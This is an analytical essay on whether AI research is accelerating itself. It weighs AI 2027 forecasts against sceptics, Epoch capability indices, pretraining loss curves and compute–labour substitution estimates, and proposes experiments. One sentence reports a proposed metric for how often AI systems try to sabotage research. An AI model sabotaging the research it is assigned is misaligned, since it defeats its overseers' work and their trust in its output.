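Carlini then brought Kapoor and Narayanan together with Larsen, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo from the *AI 2027* side. Asterisk published the resulting article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in November 2025. *Common Ground* defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can therefore do almost everything they do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will behave more or less like a normal technology until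 strong AGI exists.

| What both sides expected | How the *AI 2027* authors saw it | How Narayanan and Kapoor saw it |
|---|---|---|
| AI could beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Some, such as RE-Bench, help to show how close AI research is to automation | High scores don't mean that the underlying job is easy to automate |
| At the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably | Such flaws will probably be fixed within ten years, plausibly within five | Fixing them will probably take much longer |
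| Automating parts of AI research speeds it up, but not dramatically | The pace rises dramatically once AI does all of the research | Feedback from the real world continues to limit the pace |
| Strong AGI probably won't arrive before 2029 | Individual medians ran from 2030 to 2035 | It isn't coming any time soon |

Both camps share the predictions in the first column, so they will be right or wrong together, and none of these predictions could separate them. For example, both will have been right if AI passes every benchmark in 2027 and still can't be trusted with an airline's website in 2029.

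In their workshop report, Toner and colleagues describe a ladder of research tasks that helps to explain why the search failed. The rungs, from lowest to highest, are software engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting the direction of research. Both camps expected AI to climb the lower rungs, where most of the benchmarks are, but they disagreed about the top. Toner and colleagues warn that little evidence about the top may appear until shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from each rung to the next. If it takes two years to get from the first rung to the second and then six months to reach the third, that is some evidence about when it will reach the fourth, although a sceptic can always reply that the last rung is a different kind of problem.

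The joint essay ended by calling for metrics that would distinguish the two futures before they arrive, and its authors said they were already working on some together. It isn't clear that they have produced any. Narayanan's group has tested AI agents on open-ended research in its CRUX project, but he presents that as the group's own work. When members of the two camps revisited the question in the autumn of 2026, they relied on figures from Anthropic and METR.

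By then, the *AI 2027* authors no longer held one of the predictions the two sides had shared a year earlier, that the world of early 2029 would look basically like today's. In November 2026 they gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Such AI is close to what the essay meant by strong AGI. If Narayanan and Kapoor still hold the shared prediction, the state of the world at the start of 2029 has become a test between the two sides.

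### How the authors of *AI 2027* scored themselves

*AI 2027* gives dates for its speed-ups, which anyone can check, but no probabilities. Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario was published, and other members of the team expected it even later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the scenario as "80th percentile fast", meaning that about four futures in five would be slower. A delay of a year or two would therefore have been only weak evidence against the authors' views.

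At first they thought AI progress was behind the scenario's schedule. Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going "somewhat slower", and an update put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The joint essay shows that their median forecasts for strong AGI also moved later between April and November 2025, from 2028 to 2030 for Kokotajlo, from 2031 to 2035 for Lifland, and from 2031 to 2033 for Larsen.

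In August 2026 the team changed how it forecasts when AI will take over all coding. It had relied on METR's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, but nobody knew what length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, switched to the uplift that AI gives software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and assume that the remainder keeps doubling at a steady rate. An uplift of 1.5 would grow to 2, then 3, then 5. They project the uplift forward to the level at which a company would rather fire its human programmers than give up AI for coding. The change made the forecasts only slightly earlier.

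Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger revision. METR had estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. (Counted in logarithms, 80% of a doubling is $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.74.) They calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, though that figure depends on how one converts between the scenario's multipliers for algorithmic progress and METR's figure for progress overall.

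The team's own August model is a better way to score its forecasts than the scenario, because the model produced probabilities. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive, it put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November at under 4%. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that METR's figure is evidence against the model, and they examined several ways the model might have gone wrong. They all now think AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

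This doesn't show that the sceptics lost, because calculating a likelihood ratio also requires the probability a sceptic would have given to the same 1.7-fold speed-up, and no prominent sceptic had published one. If a sceptic had said 1%, the result would favour Kokotajlo's model by up to 4 to 1. If the sceptic had also said 4%, it would favour neither. In the joint essay, both sides had agreed that partial automation wouldn't speed up research dramatically. A doubling while people still direct the work looks like a failure of that prediction, but they never specified how large a speed-up would count as dramatic.

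### What the sceptics have committed to

Narayanan and Kapoor have said most plainly what would count against their view of AI as a normal technology. They accept that it will have failed or stopped being useful if strong AGI is developed and deployed within ten years of the joint essay. This is a real commitment, but most of the decisions that depend on the answer will have been made by then. The essay also lets them keep their framework if strong AGI arrives more gradually.

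In September 2026 Narayanan made a prediction that could be checked sooner. Anthropic had published a chart showing how much of its research was done by AI, at several levels of automation. The highest level, which seemed to mean complete autonomy on a task, was still at 0%. Narayanan expected no discontinuity even when AI could do 100% of the tasks in most cognitive jobs. On this view, people can hand AI whatever they understand well enough to specify, and they keep the work in between, which is hard to formalise but still essential.

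The argument relies on what happened in software. A year earlier, many people thought output would explode once AI could write nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, and Narayanan says they release software only moderately faster, with unclear benefits for users. Researchers might likewise become far more productive while science as a whole slows down, especially if they all use similar models and their ideas become more alike. Narayanan thinks real progress becomes visible only in hindsight, which would make this prediction hard to test with a monthly measurement.

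"No discontinuity" is also hard to score. Suppose AI takes over nearly every task at a laboratory in 2027 and the pace of progress climbs smoothly to four times its old level. Kokotajlo would probably call that the early stages of an explosion, while Narayanan could fairly point out that there was no sudden jump. The prediction needs a number, such as progress no faster than twice the old pace a year after AI starts doing 90% of the tasks.

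In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that an explosion should show up as acceleration in measured progress. In September 2026 he saw no sign of that, and he saw companies needing exponentially more resources just to keep up the pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic, published less than two months later, challenges his claim that nothing was accelerating. It doesn't necessarily challenge his claim about the loop, since a single doubling needn't compound.

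Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop is too weak, but by much less. They estimate the effect at 9% per index point against a threshold of 15%, so it would need to be about 1.7 times as strong, compared with 5 to 10 times for Naam. The two calculations don't measure quite the same thing, but a finding that the loop had become three times stronger would probably change Cunningham and colleagues' minds but not Naam's. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing so too.

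Fast progress by itself wouldn't contradict what many sceptics expect. In *Lossy self-improvement* (March 2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argued that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff. He still expected a year or more of rapid progress, partly because coding assistants were making research much easier. The past year's rapid gains therefore don't count against a sceptic like Lambert, because he and the believers both predicted them.

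Two forecasters have come close to giving different probabilities for the same event. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, discuss the chance of a software intelligence explosion. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance within three years, because he thinks the evidence for the feedback loop is too weak to support a higher figure. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. At 20% and 50%, an explosion within three years would favour Kokotajlo's forecast by 2.5 to 1, and three years without one would favour Erdil's by 1.6 to 1. Both agree that the difference isn't huge and that either figure is high enough to need a plan.

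For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Someone who expects superintelligence that year, as Kokotajlo does, presumably expects those things too, so seeing them would be poor evidence against him. Kokotajlo's prediction is more useful. He thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated during 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If Kokotajlo's figure is 55% and a sceptic's is 5%, full automation by the end of 2027 would favour Kokotajlo by 11 to 1. If people are still needed, the result would favour the sceptic by about 2 to 1. The olympiad result favoured Yudkowsky by as much, but this prediction is about AI research itself.

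## Which published measurements could separate self-acceleration from growing inputs?

Nobody will know until the end of 2027 whether Kokotajlo was right about fully automated AI research, but companies and outside researchers publish figures that might favour one camp sooner. Some measure activity inside the companies, such as how much code AI writes, and others measure how fast the models improve.

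### Code written by AI

By June 2026 Claude was writing at least 80% of Anthropic's code, and over 90% according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. The exact figure hardly matters, because both camps expected it to be high. Suppose a believer had given a 95% chance that AI would be writing most of a leading company's code by mid-2026. A sceptic who, like Lambert, expects coding assistants to be very useful might have given it 80%. The result would then favour the believer by a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which is less than one deciban of evidence.

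Figures on research judgement are rarer and more informative. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the researcher's. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Many sceptics expect people to keep doing this kind of work for a long time, so they would have thought a rise of 13 percentage points in five months less likely. On Anthropic's September chart, however, the highest level of automation was still at 0%.

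Anthropic also measures how much code its contributors merge. In the second quarter of 2026, they merged eight times as much per person per day as in 2021–2024. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa worked out what this implies for a researcher's total output, which includes much more than code.

### From faster coding to faster research

Kwa divides research into coding and everything else. If researchers used to spend a share $\beta$ of their time on coding, and AI makes coding $g$ times as fast, their total output rises by a factor

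$$U=\left[\beta\,g^{\,\sigma-1}+(1-\beta)\right]^{1/(\sigma-1)}$$

The *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$, measures how easily one kind of work makes up for a shortage of the other. At $\sigma=0$, extra code is useless without more ideas and analysis, and the formula becomes Amdahl's law. At $\sigma=1$, the formula becomes $U=g^{\beta}$. At high values, researchers can compensate for a shortage of ideas by coding more, perhaps by trying every option. The table assumes that coding used to take half of researchers' time and that AI doesn't help with the rest.

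| Elasticity | Uplift if coding is 8 times as fast | Uplift if code output is 8 times as high | Coding speed-up implied by that output | Time now spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.75 | 23 | 17% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.83 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.91 | 4.8 | 83% |

If we know only that coding has become eight times as fast, we can't tell whether the uplift is 2.2 or 4.5, because nobody knows $\sigma$ for AI research. Code output gives a much narrower range for the uplift because it also reflects how researchers choose to spend their time. If code is a poor substitute for other work, they shift time to the other work, so coding must become 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If it is a good substitute, they spend most of the day coding, and coding only needs to become 4.8 times as fast.

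The range is narrow partly by luck, because the estimates for different elasticities cross when output is about 7.4 times its old level (the square of $e$). If output rose fortyfold, the same formula would give an uplift of 3.6 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 11 at an elasticity of 2. As output grows beyond the crossing point, counting code therefore gives a less precise estimate of uplift.

Lines of code are also a poor measure of output. In an earlier METR trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Correcting for this by a factor of 1.8 reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 2. People also use AI to make things they would never have written by hand, such as a web page for viewing a project's dependencies, and these may add little to the research. Kwa still puts the uplift from coding agents at about 2.5,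 though others at METR disagree.

Even an exact figure for uplift would leave the pace of progress uncertain, because research also needs compute. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, which multiplies the labour factor to the power 0.55 by the compute factor to the power 0.45. With no change in compute, uplifts of 2.2, 2.8 and 4.5 would speed up progress by factors of 1.5, 1.8 and 2.3. The same eightfold speed-up in coding could therefore put a company above or below Anthropic's threshold of a twofold speed-up in progress. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Kwa also notes that compute is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's rule multiplies research input by about 1.6 without any help from AI.

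### Other signs of automation

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes fourteen metrics that companies could report. Some concern safety, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research. Others are relevant to acceleration, but as with the coding figures, ordinary growth or a change of plans could produce the same numbers.

| Metric | Effect of more automation | What else could have that effect |
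|---|---|---|
| Share of research spending that goes on compute | Rises | Larger training runs, dearer chips, waste |
| Share of compute that runs AI inside the company | Rises | More efficient training, changes in customer demand |
| How researchers spend their time | Moves from coding to directing and checking AI | New company priorities |
| Number of researchers | Eventually falls | A funding squeeze or a change of strategy |
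| Compute needed to reach a given test score | Falls faster | Human discoveries, better data, larger scale |

The number of researchers could even rise as automation spreads, since people become more valuable while some essential task still needs them. That remaining task could also keep a company from speeding up much after automating nearly all its research. If AI then took over the last human task, such as setting the direction of research, progress might speed up sharply while the metrics barely changed. Chan and colleagues recommend reading several metrics together. This helps rule out causes that affect only one metric, but a large new investment in compute would affect several at once.

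### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Measurements of the models themselves bear more directly on the disagreement. A single benchmark tracks progress poorly over several years, because earlier models score nearly 0% on it and leading models soon score nearly 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks to cover a wider range of ability.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and assume that the model's score is

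$$\text{score}(m,b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a model one unit more capable scores 88% and a model one unit less capable scores 12%. Ho and colleagues found the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models tested on different benchmarks are still comparable if other models were tested on both. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

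The size of an index point depends on this formula. *General capability and capabilities generally* compares the index with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. A rise from 8 points a year to 16 is a doubling of the rate on this scale, but might not be on another.

### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks for a change of pace between December 2021 and December 2025. Out of 149 models, the researchers kept the 17 that had set a new record. They fitted one straight line to the records, then two lines joined at a bend, trying 5,000 dates for the bend. The best fit put it at 8 April 2024. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 a year after it, 1.85 times as fast. Resampling the data gave a 90% range of 1.3 to 3.1 for that ratio. The data favoured the bent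 line over the straight one by a factor of 5.7, or nearly 8 decibans, but the researchers didn't compare the bent line with smooth exponential growth.

Those 8 decibans are evidence that progress sped up, but they don't identify the cause. The bend roughly coincides with the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies train them by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts and the training rewards the successful ones. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, that AI agents were not yet good enough to speed up research much and that nobody proposed them as the cause. The pace of progress apparently nearly doubled without any self-acceleration.

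A sceptic can use this as a base rate. One such event in four years suggests, very roughly, a 40% chance of another in any two-year period. If self-acceleration would make a measured doubling 90% likely over the same period, the likelihood ratio is about 2.3. That is only slightly higher than the ratio of 2 in the earlier example, where the sceptic's probability rose from 5% to only 9.5%.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later checked whether the bend depended on the index or on the curve shapes tried earlier. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted results up to six months beyond the data it was fitted to. Three of the four measures had sped up: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Across these, two straight lines described progress best, one for reasoning models and one for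 the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

A single important discovery might produce two straight lines. If gains were compounding, a curve that keeps getting steeper should eventually predict better than the two lines. Several such curves did almost as well on individual measures, so the study is only slight evidence against compounding. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and companies haven't trained models for such conditions. The three measures that showed acceleration rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the pace of progress in other areas may have changed less.

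To test how quickly another acceleration could be detected, Ho and colleagues simulated benchmark scores for models that suddenly start to improve twice as fast. With moderate noise, their method detected the change within two or three months if all models sped up, and took longer if only a quarter of them did. But it also gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. Even if the method caught every real doubling, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely with a doubling as without one, which is about 4 decibans of evidence. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it only as a prompt for further investigation. On real scores, it estimated the 2024 speed-up at 1.95 times, just under their alarm threshold of 2.

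### Splitting progress between compute and algorithms

An acceleration would be better evidence if we could subtract the effect of growing compute. Ho and colleagues attempt this with a second equation,

$$C_m=k\ln F_m+b$$

where $F_m$ is the compute used to train the model, $k$ is the gain in capability from extra compute, and $b$ represents the quality of the algorithms. To estimate $k$, they needed models of different sizes that shared the same algorithms and data. Only three families had enough published results, all of them versions of Meta's LLaMA, and the average $k$ was 0.168. Among leading models, $b$ rose by about 0.297 a year. A company would have to multiply its training compute by $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6, to gain as much without better algorithms. Leading models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, so algorithms account for a little over half.

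The figure of 6 is very uncertain. Estimates based on the different LLaMA families range from 1 to 50, so the pace of algorithmic progress could double without being detectable in these data. Most of the uncertainty comes from $k$, and companies could reduce it by publishing results for small and large models trained the same way.

Outsiders often have to guess at training compute as well, because many leading companies stopped disclosing it in 2024. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that people tend to guess too high. Most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If outsiders guessed correctly for a company's last model but guessed five times the true figure for its new one, then by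 Ho and colleagues' equation they would attribute to compute 0.27 units of progress, or about eleven months' worth, that came from algorithms.

More accurate figures would separate the effects of compute from those of algorithms, but they would not separate AI's discoveries from people's. If $b$ began to rise twice as fast, the cause might be AI assistance, more researchers, more compute for their experiments or one unusually good idea.

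### What sped up Anthropic's models in 2026?

In the spring of 2026, Todd considered why Anthropic's Mythos model appeared to represent six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. His four possible explanations lead to different expectations about what happens next.

| Explanation | What should follow | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| A fluke, or a company catching up | The next models return to the industry's trend | Scores for several more models from every leading company |
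| An unusually large training run | Progress slows when compute can't keep growing as fast | Training compute for each model |
| General skill at long tasks | Scores keep accelerating, mainly on long tasks | Separate trends for different kinds of task |
| AI making researchers more productive | Algorithms improve faster for the same compute and staff | Measured uplift, research compute and staff numbers |

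Comparisons with other companies' models support the idea that Anthropic was catching up. Anthropic's version of the index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, according to the reference page *Epoch AI*. Outsiders converted the scores anyway to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google, and found it roughly on the industry's existing trend. Lorica notes that METR's later estimate of a doubling at Anthropic also drops to a factor of 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

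Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested that it was about five times as large. Todd took this as evidence of an unusually large training run. McCandlish's figures make this evidence less convincing, though a company can also make a large jump from a small base. Anthropic's staff reported that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but Greenblatt thought 1.6 times was closer to the truth. Todd estimated that a 1.6-fold productivity gain would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.2, far short of the threefold jump that Mythos seemed to represent.

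nostalgebraist has since proposed that Anthropic's acceleration is the one from 2024 arriving late. Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist found that OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024 and Anthropic's about twofold in late 2025. Neither has clearly sped up twice on the ECI. Perhaps OpenAI simply began large-scale reinforcement learning earlier. Such a gain might not last. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues that reinforcement learning can grow unusually fast only until it uses about as much compute as the rest of training, and that the catch-up would bring the long-run trend forward by less than a year.

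If late reinforcement learning caused Anthropic's speed-up, OpenAI shouldn't speed up a second time merely because its engineers now use coding agents. A second doubling of OpenAI's pace on the ECI would count against that explanation, unless OpenAI's compute had also started growing faster.

Todd also suggested two economic indicators. The price of renting AI chips, which usually drops about 30% a year, had risen 30% in four months, as one would expect if better software had made each chip more valuable. Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, and Todd wanted to see whether that would continue once the company could no longer take customers from OpenAI. Neither indicator is much evidence for or against self-acceleration, because popular coding tools would raise both chip rental prices and revenue even if they didn't speed up AI research.

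### The loss curves

In November 2026, signs of a new acceleration at OpenAI did appear, though in a different measurement. Companies begin training a model by having it predict the next fragment of text, over and over, in an enormous collection of documents. This stage is *pretraining*. The *loss*, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts $N$ fragments $x_1,\dots,x_N$ of text that it hasn't seen:

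$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

The loss falls as the model gives higher probabilities to what actually comes next. A drop of 0.1 means these probabilities have risen by about 10% on average. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so its late arrival can't explain a fall in the loss.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of 13 OpenAI models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) took the data as rare confirmation from inside a company that pretraining still yields gains.

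Growing inputs offer a good explanation for a sevenfold change, even though it looks like dramatic evidence of self-acceleration. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The fix would have let OpenAI train a few progressively larger models with compute it had been unable to use well. If so, the old rate was unusually slow and the new one is temporary. gw calls this explanation the "null hypothesis to beat", without insisting that it is what happened.

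OpenAI could test part of gw's explanation by publishing the training compute of the 13 models. If larger runs fully explain the improvement, the new models should lie on the same curve of loss against compute as the old ones. If they lie well below it, OpenAI has also found better methods or data. Two years' worth of human research arriving together would also put them below the curve, so the comparison would test the role of compute more decisively than the role of AI.

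Anthropic replied on 4 December 2026 with its own curve in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which shows that its models' losses have also fallen over time. Three of the models, from August, September and November, were unreleased. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors, and its capability score was well above that of Anthropic's best public model, 机器之心 reports. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes are comparable, as the Japanese site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. Together with McCandlish's disclosure about compute, the falling losses suggest that better methods and data accounted for much of the improvement in 2026. They can't show whether Claude or Anthropic's staff developed those methods and data.

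Loss also fails to reflect much of the progress. The losses below come from OpenAI's data, and the capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than either, but scored only ten points above GPT-4o. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Tracking only the loss would have missed almost all of the acceleration in 2024.

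Developers can also shift the loss by changing how they train a model or format the test, oaoage notes. A model that trains on more code should predict OpenAI's code better even if it hasn't improved at anything else. Pachocki wants companies to agree on limits on loss and stay within them until they can monitor their models well enough. Anthropic objects that this would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Loss does have one clear advantage over raw compute as a basis for such limits, because it reflects gains in efficiency, as a METR employee argues in a comment that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

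The loss curves may be more useful for forecasting than for explaining the past year. If gw is right, OpenAI's loss should start falling more slowly once it has used up its backlog of ideas and compute. If AI assistance is responsible, the fast pace should continue. Suppose the chance that the loss falls at more than three times its old rate throughout 2027 is 75% under self-acceleration and 25% under gw's explanation. The likelihood ratio would then be 3 if the fast pace lasts and one-third if it doesn't. A company could also keep the loss falling quickly by buying enough new chips, so the result would be evidence that strong only if OpenAI also published its compute.

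## Which experiments would measure whether AI research feeds on itself?

No leading AI company has ever had a fixed stock of chips, so even figures for OpenAI's training compute couldn't show whether its software would have kept improving without more chips. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill argue that experts disagree so widely about the feedback loop mainly because the data are poor, and that we would now learn more from experiments than from further analysis of old records.

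### Estimating r from OpenAI's budget

Ho and Whitfill's own estimate of $r$, the returns to research, illustrates the problem. When software efficiency and research input both grow steadily, $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of input. Research input combines compute for experiments with human labour, so

$$r=\frac{g_S}{\epsilon\,g_K+(1-\epsilon)\,g_L}$$

where $g_S$, $g_K$ and $g_L$ are the annual growth rates of efficiency, compute and labour in natural logarithms (0.69 is a doubling and 1.1 a tripling). The weight $\epsilon$ is the percentage by which research input rises when compute rises by 1%.

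Since late 2022, OpenAI's compute spending has grown at about 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85. For $\epsilon$, Ho and Whitfill used compute's share of the research budget, which is a fair guide if markets are competitive. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, a share of 59%. Counting only research staff and including their equity raises the share to about 75%, and they settled on 0.67. With efficiency growing at 1.1 a year, the usual estimate for language models,

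$$r=\frac{1.1}{0.67\times1.3+0.33\times0.85}\approx0.96$$

This value of $r$ is so close to the tipping point of 1 that small errors could change which side it falls on. If efficiency grew 3.2-fold a year instead of threefold, $r$ would be above 1. If it grew sixfold, as Ho and colleagues later estimated from benchmark scores, $r$ would be about 1.6.

But in a software intelligence explosion only AI labour grows, while the compute for experiments stays the same. If labour keeps its one-third weight, the number to compare with 1 is $(1-\epsilon)\,r$, or about 0.32. Better growth figures are unlikely to raise this above 1, because efficiency would have to grow more than 30-fold a year. Alternatively, compute would have to be less than about 16% of the research budget.

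A different assumption about labour would rescue it more easily. The correction assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for a lack of compute, with the same weight however many there are. If a huge AI workforce could replace experiments much more easily than that, the correction would disappear, leaving $r$ at 0.96, or at 1.6 with the faster estimate of software progress.

The data have other faults. When Ho and Whitfill measured research input by counting published papers instead, their central estimates of $r$ were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but dividing these estimates by three puts them all below 1. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as a computer vision technique adopted in language models. OpenAI's accounts omit the academic research that its staff rely on. Academic inputs probably grew more slowly,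 so including them would raise $r$. Efficiency is also hard to measure, because the available figure is an average over several years and doesn't show whether progress was steady.

Even perfect data might not be enough, because economists built the equation for whole economies, where inputs grow by a few percent a year, and an explosion would multiply them many times over. The equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in five minutes. It also counts smarter AI researchers as more researchers, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers each one is worth.

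### Can researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour replaces compute by estimating the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which Kwa used for coding and other research work. In their model, the condition for an explosion on fixed hardware depends on whether $\sigma$ is above or below 1.

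| Elasticity between labour and compute | What an explosion requires | Result if $r$ is 0.96 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | $r$ above 1 | Just misses |
| Exactly 1 | $(1-\epsilon)\,r$ above 1 | Falls far short, at 0.32 |
| Below 1 | New ideas getting easier to find as software improves | Impossible while ideas get harder to find |

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using much more compute per researcher, compute and researchers are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu found that each 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute went with a 2.58% rise in compute per researcher, so $\sigma$ is 2.58 and an explosion is possible.

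They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models and that raw compute is useful only for running them. The largest models grew so quickly that the price of such an experiment rose faster than researchers' pay, even as chips got cheaper. Under this assumption, data from the same companies and years gave a $\sigma$ of −0.10. In the model, $\sigma$ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If $\sigma$ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

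Neither estimate is reliable enough to change an opponent's mind much. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As a result, the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changes in their data, and they warn that the estimate based on it could be badly wrong. The other estimate, 2.58, falls to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated another way. They call the two results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, so taken literally it would rule out an explosion under their own conditions.

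### Giving researchers different amounts of compute

Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly allocating compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much each group improves the software. Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials as well. In company records, the firms with the most compute may also have the best staff, which makes the two effects hard to separate. Random allocation removes that problem.

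An experiment could give several dozen teams a month to find more efficient ways to train a small language model, with some teams randomly assigned a tenth as much compute as the others. People who expect an intelligence explosion would predict that the teams with less compute would choose their experiments more carefully and lose relatively little progress. Sceptics who emphasise the importance of compute would expect those teams' progress to fall nearly as much as their compute. The trial could also vary the amount of labour. The table shows how research input would change at different elasticities of substitution between compute and labour, if compute starts with two-thirds of the weight.

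| Elasticity | A tenth of the compute | 4 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 0.32 | 1.8 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With four times as many people, the camps might predict 1.8 and 1.3, and differences between teams could easily hide the gap. With a hundred times the labour, the predictions are 20 and 1.5. An experimenter can't hire a hundred times as many researchers for a trial, but can give a team a hundred times as many AI agents, while holding its compute for experiments fixed and paying for the agents from a separate budget.

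If the extra agents achieved little, a believer in acceleration could blame the agents' poor judgement instead of the shortage of compute. So the trial would need to give some teams extra compute as well as extra agents. If those teams did much better, compute was probably the obstacle. If they did no better, the agents were probably at fault, or the task had no improvements left to find. A month of work on a small model might also be a poor guide to years of work on large ones.

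### Do small experiments predict large ones?

Compute would matter less if researchers could learn what they need from tiny training runs. Ho and Whitfill propose testing whether methods that work in small runs still work in large ones. A sceptic would expect many of the gains to shrink or vanish as the runs grow, and a believer would expect most to survive.

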